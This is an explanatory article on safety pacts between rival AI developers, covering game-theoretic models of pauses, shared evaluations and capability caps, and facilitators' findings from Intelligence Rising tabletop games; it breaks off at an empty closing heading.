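# Safety Pacts Between Rival AI Developers: How They Form and Break in Strategy Games and in Practice

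## What a safety pact is and how a strategy game tests one

A safety pact is an agreement between rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) that each will limit or check its own work for safety on the understanding that the others do the same. Players of strategy games about AI sometimes write such agreements and then break them. Intelligence Rising is a role-play game in which teams act for governments and technology companies over a decade or more of imagined AI progress. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signs a treaty promising to do no research that advances AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then does the research in secret. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) cite this as an example of the deception they saw in most games, but they do not say who else signed the treaty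 or what became of it.

The Microsoft team defected. Defection means breaking a pact, openly or in secret, while others keep it. Verification is how the parties check that everyone complies, and the team evidently expected that nobody could check its compliance well enough.

A company can also make a safety promise whether or not its rivals do, which is called a unilateral commitment, whereas a promise in a pact depends on rivals making one too. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offered a pact when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic thought a pause by one company alone would change which company led the field and do little else.

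A government rule also differs from a pact in that it binds developers whether or not they agree to it. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out a scheme under which developers would stop certain work whenever one of their models failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The scheme's four versions range from no agreement at all to a legal duty.

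| Version | What holds a developer to the pause | Who checks | Is it a safety pact? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | No, each developer decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers, with penalties | The other developers | Yes |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with one shared auditor | The auditor | Yes, although the developers sign nothing with each other |
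| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | No, it is a government rule |

A treaty between states applies to a developer only through the government that has authority over it. The games don't always keep such treaties separate from safety pacts. The United States and China lead most of the treaties that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, with companies in support, but in the Microsoft example a company signs in its own name. That agreement was a safety pact if rival companies signed on the same terms, whatever the players called it. If only governments signed alongside Microsoft, the company had made a promise to states without any matching promise from its competitors.

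### Joint pauses, shared evaluations and capability caps

In a joint pause, the parties stop or slow some kind of AI development for a time. The treaty in the Microsoft example was a pause that would end once the safety research was finished. According to Alaga and Schuett, a developer whose model failed a test would have to stop training it further, releasing it, giving customers full access to similar models already on sale, and publishing related research. The other developers would then stop the same work on their own similar models. Alaga and Schuett warn that a pause might cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue and weaken its market position.

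A developer can see when a rival releases a product, but it can't see a training run inside the rival's data centre, so it would need some way to check. Alaga and Schuett suggest programmes that let employees report a breach to a trusted party, or an outside body with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. The parties would also have to agree on which models count as "similar", and Alaga and Schuett leave that measure to later research. Anthropic's conditions are stricter. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and the pact would have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who rules on disputes. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes another worry from Anthropic's essay, that a bad actor might use a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". The Microsoft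 team does this in the game, and Anthropic gives the risk as a reason to build verification first.

Shared evaluation requires less restraint and more openness. Under such a pact, developers test each other's models, or exchange test methods and results. A competitor gets to examine a developer's model, perhaps before release, and learns where it fails. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, scrutiny of one laboratory by another was among the least popular proposals, although more people agreed with it than disagreed. It scored 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from the laboratories gave it 1.2 and academics gave it 0.3, but with so few people the gap was not statistically significant.

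Shared evaluation is attractive because a rival that runs the tests, or at least reads the results, can partly verify the pact. But tests on one model cannot show whether the other company kept back a stronger one or changed the tested model before selling it. To check this, the rival would need a full list of the other company's large models.

A capability cap is a pact not to build or release systems above an agreed level of ability. It burdens the parties very unequally, since a company at the frontier gives up the use of its lead, while a company well below the cap gives up nothing until it nears the cap. To check a cap, a rival would need a measure of ability that both sides accept and results on it for every large system, including those a company keeps for its own staff. A cap on release alone would be much easier to check than a cap on building. Choosing the level is also hard. Alaga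 and Schuett count the danger threshold, the test result at which a developer must stop, among the most important and difficult parts of their scheme. They also point out that developers who test their own models can, intentionally or not, run the tests in a way that keeps the models below the threshold.

Real proposals mix these forms. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, when one developer shares a test result showing that a model has crossed the danger threshold, all the developers pause. The threshold then works much like a cap until someone shows that the models are safe enough to continue.

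### How a tabletop exercise runs

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, a role-play in which teams act for governments, companies or other bodies as a scenario unfolds. A facilitator runs the game and decides what the players' actions lead to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place this format between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and their answers usually don't change the scenario. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan. In a tabletop exercise, the players' choices do change the scenario, but one facilitator can often manage the whole game.

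Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Most sessions have 8 to 12 players. Each round represents two years and a session often covers ten to fourteen years, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, where much of the design began. Play typically continues until a team develops radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI in the game, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. A session takes about four hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the team had put a lot of work into a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work", though a version of about three hours exists. Gruetzemacher also finds that people who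 play online get distracted by their email.

Each turn begins with negotiation, when teams can talk to whomever they like. Every team then commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen for that turn. A team can take up to two "policy actions", which players write in their own words and which can be almost anything, including a tax, a treaty or a spying operation. Each team also divides its research effort across a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances unlock others. A team may keep either kind of action secret.

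The facilitator then resolves everything at once, using scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget as a guide. Dice settle much of the uncertainty, but free-form actions still require judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed somewhat, for example in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. An earlier paper on the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), describes how the facilitator ends the cycle by telling each team privately what its hidden actions achieved, or by reporting results to everyone in a "world update" that opens the next turn.

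A secret breach like Microsoft's would follow these steps roughly as follows. The team agrees to the treaty during negotiation and announces it as a public action. In the same turn, it assigns researchers to the forbidden work and marks that choice as secret. The facilitator rolls for the research in private, and the other teams hear only about the treaty. They may believe for several turns that the company is keeping the treaty, unless one of them uses its cyber power to look inside.

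A debrief follows the last turn. The facilitator reveals any information still hidden, and players discuss how well they served their roles and which rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues consider this stage crucial, partly because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

Negotiation and free-form actions let players make a pact on any terms they can think of, although a team with only two policy actions per turn has to leave something else undone to make one. Players can break a pact through secret research. They can check on each other by espionage or by writing inspections into the agreement, and an optional rule covers inspections. Once the parties have settled on an AI treaty, the facilitator can hold a "defection check", asking each of them in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. The facilitator also tells them how easy cheating would be, given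 how much effort the players put into verification. Usually at least one party cheats. Verification therefore changes the odds of a successful breach, but the facilitator decides by how much.

In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues asked players to pursue their role's goals within real-world limits, but not to be too conservative. They said about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely to happen. A betrayal in such a game may therefore be a player's honest guess at what a company would do or a deliberate long shot.

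The roles in a game determine which pacts can form. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit that published the AI 2027 scenario about very rapid AI progress, runs an exercise in which the facilitator plays the rest of the world under the name "Reality". In a recent session, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, compared with two years in Intelligence Rising. The roles include the US government, China, the press and the AIs themselves, but only one leading AI company. Steven Adler, who played the AI in another session, recalls in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that he had to roll dice at the start to find out the AI's values. These roles let players explore whether a company controls its own system or whether two governments make a deal, but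 leave little room for a pact between two companies. In the Day After AGI exercises on artificial general intelligence, run by the US research organisation RAND, everyone plays a senior official advising on the American response to a crisis, so no player can sign for a developer.

### Why people game this subject

Avin and colleagues draw on earlier work on gaming and forecasting to identify the problems that suit role-play. In these problems, the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties with conflicting aims, the options open to them are poorly known, large changes are in prospect, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Agreements between AI developers meet all these conditions. Avin and colleagues also cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting the outcomes of conflicts. Experts and novices alike forecast badly when asked to imagine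 themselves in the other side's position, while groups that took on the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to what the real parties had decided. Nobody can yet compare forecasts with real decisions for a pact over RTAI, because there is no historical record of such pacts.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* compares predicting the arrival of superhuman AI to predicting a third world war, except that AI is an even larger departure from past cases. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out scenarios over Taiwan. Games also make broken promises easier to study. A company that secretly breaks a real pact may never get caught, but in a game the facilitator knows about the breach from the start and everyone hears of it in the debrief.

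Intelligence Rising was built mainly for teaching, though, and its designers treat what it shows about possible futures as a useful extra. That affects how well it can be used to answer the two most important questions about safety pacts: how often they form and hold, and what breaks them. Measuring frequency requires counting the games in which players made a pact and the pacts that survived to the last turn. Published reports mostly offer the impressions of the people who ran the games, with few counts, so they are a better guide to how pacts fail than to how often.

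## Why a pact that helps every developer can still break

A pact can leave every developer better off and still give each a reason to cheat. The example below shows how, using invented numbers.

Two developers are close to building a very powerful AI system. Each values winning the race at 100 and losing it at zero, and an accident leaves both with nothing. If both keep a pact to go slowly, each has a 0.5 chance of winning and the accident risk is 5%, so each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If both race, their chances stay even but the accident risk rises to 30%, so each expects 35. If only one races, it has a 0.8 chance of winning and the accident risk is 20%, so it expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, while the developer that kept the pact expects 16.

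| What a developer can expect | If its rival keeps the pact | If its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It keeps the pact | 47.5 | 16 |
| It races | 64 | 35 |

Racing scores higher in both columns of the table, so each developer races no matter what it expects the other to do. Both end up with 35 when they could have had 47.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Microsoft team that secretly did its forbidden research made the choice in the bottom left cell.

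Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the same problem as a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also profit from being early, and the paper suggests the most plausible reason they avoid such a race is that regulators, liability law and customers penalize an established industry for its failures. They think AI companies face less of this pressure, partly because customers can't judge how safe a system is and partly because much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

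### How likely detection has to be

The table leaves out the chance of getting caught. Suppose the rival detects a breach with probability p and responds by racing too, early enough to cancel the head start. The defector then gets 35 if it is caught and 64 if not, or 64 − 29p on average. This is less than the 47.5 it would get if both kept the pact only when p is above 16.5/29, or about 57%. The rival's threat is believable because a developer that discovers a breach does better by racing (35) than by keeping the pact alone (16).

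Penalizing detected defectors lowers the chance of detection the pact needs to hold. If a detected defector also loses 20, its average payoff is 64 − 49p, where p is the chance of detection, and the pact holds once p passes about 34%. Even with a penalty of 100, the whole value of winning, p must pass about 13%, so the parties always need some verification. During Intelligence Rising's defection check, the facilitator tells each party how easy cheating would be, which gives players a rough idea of p.

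The speed of detection matters as much as the odds. The 57% figure assumes that the rival finds out in time to catch up, but a defector that stays hidden long enough may keep its lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a small model of this for agreements between states. It sets the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of winning a race at some multiple of that. The first state to defect wins about half the time if detection is fast, and much more often if it is slow. If winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing and the risk of catastrophe is 20% (again, invented figures), then defecting under fast detection is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. That is less than 1, so the agreement holds. If slow detection lets the first defector win 80% of the time, defecting is worth 1.28 and the agreement fails.

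*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes this problem for two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. A company that gets ahead of it exposes both companies to a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk grows the further ahead it gets. "Pacing" means keeping level with safety research. If each company sees the other's progress immediately, and the risk is low enough that racing remains a credible threat, a simple rule can sustain the pact. Both companies pace, but if either departs from the pact, both race for good. This rule works if and only if each company earns more when both pace than when both race. The developers in the invented example meet that condition, since each earns 47.5 when both pace and 35 when both race.

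Companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh next assume that each company's progress stays hidden from its rival for a fixed period. A company that cheats can then build a lead that it keeps even after its rival responds. If the risk of disaster is low, the pact breaks however short the delay is, and if the risk is high enough, the pact survives any delay. For risks in between, the pact survives only if the delay is no longer than a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay. This would be shared evaluation used mainly to protect a pause or a slowdown.

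The tolerable delay may also shrink as a pact ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that freeze frontier AI while the supply of computing power keeps growing. The later a secret project starts, the faster it can reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to react. In Gan's example, the countries can sustain cooperation until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, and matched safety research that both sides can verify extends it to between months 25 and 26. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism applies to any joint pause that stops training without stopping chip purchases.

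### When the difficulty is trust

The calculations so far use an accident risk of 20% for a lone defector. If that risk rises above about 41%, cheating on a rival who keeps the pact yields less than 80 × 0.594, or about 47.5, and keeping the pact has the higher payoff. Even then, racing is still the best response to a rival who races.

The result holds even if one developer racing alone is no more dangerous than two racing openly. If the accident risk is 50% whenever anyone races, a lone defector expects 40, the rival it cheats expects 10, and two racers expect 25 each. Each developer does better by keeping the pact if its rival keeps it (47.5 against 40), and better by racing if its rival races (25 against 10). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. Keeping the pact and racing are both stable outcomes,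 and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

Askell and colleagues give the general condition for keeping a pact. A developer multiplies each payoff by the chance it gives to the rival's choice, and cooperates if the total is higher than for racing. In this version of the example it must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will keep the pact. Askell and colleagues draw five factors from the condition:

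- more trust that the other side will cooperate
- a higher payoff when both cooperate (47.5 here)
- a smaller loss for a developer whose rival cheats (the 10)
- a smaller gain from cheating (the 40)
- a worse result when both race (the 25)

They also point out that both trust and distrust reinforce themselves. They admit that their table is too simple, because companies can cooperate by degrees, may cut back on safety without meaning to, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

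Writers on AI disagree about which game best describes the race between rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each state cuts safety work to the minimum, because that work slows it down and states care about how capable they are relative to each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". It argues that if building superintelligence carries a real chance of war, of losing control of the system or of political breakdown at home, neither country would want to build it unless the other did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, and adds that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race.

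These arguments depend largely on how much danger a lone racer creates for itself, which nobody has measured. The loser's payoff matters too. In the model behind *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player that loses safely keeps part of the prize, and self-interest can lead both sides to a moratorium. The first version of the invented example, with a 20% risk for a lone defector, gives the loser nothing. If a safe second place were worth 40, cheating would be worth 70.4 and keeping the pact 66.5, and a detection chance of about 18% would be enough to deter cheating. If second place were worth more than about 52, keeping the pact would be better even if cheating were sure to go undetected.

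Executives sometimes talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and models two companies that can each permanently stop development. Each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both always race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, endless racing becomes very unlikely.

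Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. When a company can quickly see that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, an improvement in monitoring can therefore break an arrangement in which both stop early, and only a much larger improvement restores it.

A company that slows down alone, hoping others will follow, can also lose money if they don't. In one numerical case from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both stable and one company has a small lead. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the outset. The loss is less than 2%, but it still leaves the leader no reason to commit unilaterally unless it expects its rival to slow down in response.

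### What a known last turn does

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach later, which makes cooperation easier. This protection disappears if everyone knows when the dealings will end. Nobody can punish a breach on the last turn, so both sides defect then. On the turn before, each side expects the other to defect next time whatever it does, so neither has a reason to cooperate and both defect again. The same reasoning carries back to the first turn. Game theorists call this backward induction, and strictly applied, it means the players never cooperate.

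Real people do cooperate, at least early on. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with students at New York University. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for four or eight rounds, and everyone knew which. They then switched partners and started again, playing 20 or 30 games in all. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 51 points per round, and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the "difficult" version, the defector got 87 and the cooperator 5.

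Embrey and colleagues also calculated how sure a player must be that the partner will cooperate until the player defects, rather than always defect, before cooperation is worth trying. The table shows that figure next to what the students did in games 16 to 30, once they had some experience.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
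| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any version. First-round cooperation varied widely between versions, in the order the confidence figure would suggest. The two middle versions require the same confidence, and their first-round rates showed no statistically significant difference. Embrey and colleagues conclude that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from cooperating, not because people struggle to reason back through more rounds.

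In the easy eight-round version, students cooperated more at the start as they gained experience, but the most common round for a first defection came one round earlier with every ten games. This unravelling was slow, and some cooperation survived in the early rounds when Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with a learning model fitted to each student. The students played as individuals for $12 to $35, so the percentages are weak evidence about companies. The pattern is more useful, because it suggests that a pact with a known end date may work well for most of its life and fail near the end.

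Intelligence Rising has no fixed last turn, but play typically stops when a team develops RTAI, and players can see that moment coming. Real developers don't know when or whether their race will end. Askell and colleagues note that it could be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, which would give developers time to punish a rival for breaking a pact. They also warn that very fast progress would make the race more like a single round, with less chance to punish anyone afterward.

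Hiding when a race will end doesn't remove the pressure to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a private risk with a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe move advances a company 1.5 steps instead of one. From the fifth round onward, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The *Falling Behind* experiment traced unsafe play to early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and the players' appetite for risk. A pact would have to deal with the fear of falling behind even if nobody knew when the race would end.

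### Races without a pact, and pledges with penalties

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), contains no pact. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

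If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, s is one half and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. In the two-team case, halving the enmity raises s to 1, which removes the danger. The invented example at the start of this section assumes full enmity, because losing there is as bad as an accident.

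In the same two-team case, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities. A leader who can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Shared evaluation reveals rivals' capabilities, so on this model a pact that only exchanges test results could speed up the race if it doesn't also limit what the parties do next. But Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy hinders trust and makes agreements harder to reach, and a joint pause or a capability cap can't survive unless the parties have some way of seeing what the others are doing.

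*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the race modelled in *To regulate or not* (2019). In that race, safe development is slower and costs more, and only companies that develop unsafely risk disaster. If unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the formulas imply that private and collective interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, companies choose safety anyway. Below it, taking risks is better for everyone, so a regulator who punished all unsafe work would do harm.

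Companies in the model can form a safety pact, in which both promise to act safely. A company that refuses may take risks without punishment. A company that promises and then cheats can lose speed, either because its partner punishes it, which also slows the partner, or because an outside institution does. Han and colleagues simulated a population in which companies copy whoever does well and five strategies compete, including one that promises safety and always cheats. When breaking a promise brought a penalty, pledges led to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk in races that end soon. At the risk levels where interests conflict, they improved safety significantly compared with punishment alone. Without a penalty, a cheat would lose only the small amount it takes to make the promise.

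The model's assumptions may favour pacts more than real conditions do. A disaster hurts only the company that took the risk, and everyone can tell whether a partner has cheated. Besides detecting cheating, a pact has to penalise the right behaviour. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that divide their computing power between research and other uses, and is fitted so that racing laboratories spend half of it on research. It then adds the AI industry's latest voluntary accord, which sets no penalties and leaves each laboratory free to choose its research share. In the model, every laboratory can therefore comply in full while the race goes on at the same speed.

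## The Intelligence Rising games

Players of Intelligence Rising decide for themselves what a pact is worth, although the rules influence them. In a formal model, each developer's payoffs are fixed in advance. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that introduces players to the game, lists two ways for a team to win. One is to hold a score for hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget 3 points above the next highest for a full turn. The other is to develop a transformative technology safely. This can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together can do as much. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops such a technology without enough safety work.

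Keeping a pact isn't one of the listed ways to win. A team that pauses along with its rivals until the game ends avoids the shared loss but doesn't win, and the slides give that result no value. This is close to the harshest kind of race, in which finishing second safely is worth nothing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly, though not explicitly, zero-sum. Partners who build RTAI together could presumably share the win, so the rules suit a joint project better than a joint pause. Teams that freeze AI research can also still compete for the four scores, and a team can win on cyber power alone.

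Each team has two policy actions per round, at least one of which must be public. Signing a treaty uses one of them, while secretly assigning researchers, which the game calls "talent", to forbidden work uses neither. The rules require a team to assign all its researchers, so a team that complies must put them on safety research or other work the treaty allows, and it gives up what the forbidden work would have earned. In the example on the slides, a new general language model brings in 1 extra talent, a product based on it adds 1 to the budget, and an automated propaganda tool adds 1 to soft power.

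A breach is riskier for a small team than for a large one because dice decide whether its research succeeds. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice and counts a 5 or a 6 as a success. In the early version that Avin and colleagues described, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a secret project with one unit of talent has a one-in-three chance of working, and a project with five units has an 87% chance.

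A final dice roll determines whether RTAI is safe. Often more than one team develops it on the last turn. Each team then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system turns out unsafe. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, a figure chosen for illustration, two systems would both be safe 64% of the time and three would all be safe 51% of the time. A safety pact that leaves out one team close to RTAI may therefore achieve little. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that even when a treaty has slowed development and nobody has managed to violate it, the ending typically still depends on a dice roll.

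### Where the evidence comes from

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their paper as the first study to report results from gaming AI futures. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The results are the recollections of three facilitators, Shahar Avin (20 games), James Fox (19) and Ross Gruetzemacher (15), who ran some of the games together. All three also helped design the game and write the paper.

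After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes by how much they had featured. One theme was agreements between states or companies. The three facilitators filled in forms for 17 games (40%) and also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had facilitated none of the games, then reminded each of them of their own forms. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three broad questions about the games, and the three sorted their answers into clusters in a session led by Saeri.

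The paper includes the clusters but not the rankings. The forms probably contain enough information to estimate how many of the 17 documented games produced an agreement, but readers can't find out. The evidence for the other 26 games is mostly memory. The three facilitators also shared lessons throughout the period, which they acknowledge makes their reflections less independent.

The players were unusually interested in AI. Five of the games, each with 20 to 60 people, took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities and six student groups, arranged the other 38. Only four of these groups were AI companies. In at least 10 games most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so.

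By the dates in the paper's appendix, 27 of the 43 games took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, including three of the four with AI companies. The facilitators noticed that later players knew more about AI risk, which tended to focus play on races and coordination. They don't report early and late games separately, so it's unclear whether agreements became more common as players learned more.

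### Agreements to slow or share RTAI

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count of pacts made, kept or broken. The table collects the words they use instead.

| Event | How often it happened |
| --- | --- |
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Teams deceived one another | In most games |
| A race led to negotiations in the endgame | Often |
| Those negotiations failed to satisfy both states | Usually |
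| Teams agreed to slow RTAI or develop it jointly | In "few games" |
| Someone defected from such an agreement | Commonly |
| A team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

Teams often tried to negotiate but seldom reached an agreement, and the agreements they did reach were often broken. It is hard to be more exact, and even a full count would leave the true defection rate very uncertain. If teams reached agreements in five games and someone defected in four of them, the defection rate would be 80%, but the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 99%.

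The agreements in these games were treaties led by the United States and China, not pacts between rival companies. A company that secretly breaks such a treaty also breaks its own government's promise to another state. American companies in the games acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, though nobody had told them to. The American government often had to offer its companies something in return for their help, such as favourable regulation.

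Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss these treaties under the heading that cooperation is hard and "usually only achieved through top down intervention". Their examples are nationalisation and partnerships between governments and companies. Neither is a safety pact, since neither requires rival developers to agree with each other.

The facilitators found that nationalisation solved the coordination problem best, especially when an international agreement backed it up. China's advantage in nationalising comes partly from how the facilitators resolve actions. When an American government team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra internal stability check to represent opposition in Congress, or a soft power contest to represent the company's lawsuits. American teams more often ended up with a partnership, in which the companies often kept the final decision on deploying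 RTAI. Few games combined nationalisation with an international agreement, and even in those, deception could break the agreement and lead to cyber or military conflict.

### The defection check

When the facilitator uses the optional defection check on a treaty, each party learns how easy cheating would be and secretly says whether it will comply. Usually at least one party tries to defect, and it is a team with significant AI research resources. The dice rolls may partly explain this, since a team with plenty of talent has a good chance of turning a secret project into a lead, while a team with little talent would risk the treaty for a project that will probably fail.

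The paper gives no scale for how easy defection is, so two facilitators could describe the same inspection system differently. It also doesn't report how often attempts to defect succeeded, so "at least one defection" includes teams that tried to cheat and failed. The check may also encourage some cheating, because the facilitator presents the option directly to every party, including players who had not thought of it, and each party knows the others are being asked the same question.

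### What "at least one defection" means

A treaty can fail often even when each party is fairly reliable. If four teams sign and each has an 80% chance of complying, independently of the others, all four comply in about 41% of games (0.8⁴) and at least one defects in the other 59%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of parties and levels of reliability.

| Chance that each party complies | Two parties | Four parties | Six parties |
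| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| 90% | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| 80% | 36% | 59% | 74% |
| 70% | 51% | 76% | 88% |

Each entry is the chance that at least one party defects. If "usually" means more than half the time, then with four parties each one complies less than about 84% of the time. The facilitators' finding would hold even if players kept their word five times out of six, so it isn't evidence that most players cheat. For the same reason, a treaty with six parties is more likely to include a cheat than a treaty with two, though it covers more of the world's AI development.

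The calculation assumes that teams decide independently, but in the games they often didn't. If China and its company always choose together, and the United States and its company do the same, there are only two decisions and the chance of a defection falls to 36%. The calculation also assumes that all four teams are equally likely to cheat, although the defectors were usually teams with a lot of research capacity. If the two weaker teams always complied and the two stronger ones each complied 64% of the time, the chance of a defection would still be 59%.

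Whether one defection ends a treaty depends on how the other parties respond. If four parties each independently have an 80% chance of complying, exactly one defects in 41% of games and two or more defect in 18%, so a treaty that could survive a single defection would break down much less often than one that collapses at the first breach. A treaty would survive most easily if the defector were far behind the leaders, but the facilitators mostly saw the opposite.

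### What companies did between themselves

The companies did cooperate, mostly on safety research and mostly in the middle of the game. Teams set up joint organisations at this stage, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a collaboration on AI safety across the American industry. Companies assigned talent to safety projects, "sometimes in coordination with each other", or founded a safety body together with a government. They also spent much time persuading governments, including the rival one, that AI safety was important. Avin and colleagues list industry-wide agreements on AI and collaborations on safety among the topics that came up at least once in the earlier free-form games, but they don't report the terms or outcomes.

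Most of this falls short of a safety pact. Companies that share safety research help everyone, but they haven't agreed to limit their own work or let a rival check it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no agreement to pause that clearly involved companies alone. The choice of teams may be one reason. In a game with Alphabet and Tencent, a pact between the companies would have to cross the divide between the US and China, and each company spends much of its time dealing with its own government.

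Joint safety work also had trouble lasting to the end of the game. Companies aiming for RTAI put most of their talent into basic research, which opened up the more advanced technologies sooner. They either ignored safety until very late or tried to get governments to share the cost. As they neared RTAI, they rushed to assign talent to the safety technologies they had missed and urged others to do the same, while preparing to deploy. Axios quotes the designers' 2024 preprint on "firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally".

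The clearest finding about restraint is that no team in the 43 games delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all games the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the chance to delay, and many players knew about the risks and had argued for safety in character. Delaying would have been a unilateral commitment rather than a pact, since nothing obliged rivals to wait as well. The choice also came at the end of the game, when nobody could punish a rival later.

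Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS frequently led to better outcomes, because it left time to verify that the technology was safe, and that such caution often prevented a catastrophe. They add that pausing this early is "perhaps less realistic". They don't say how many games included a pause, or whether the teams paused together. Players who agree to pause probably also cooperate on other things, so the pause itself may explain only part of the better outcomes.

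### What helped agreements and what broke them

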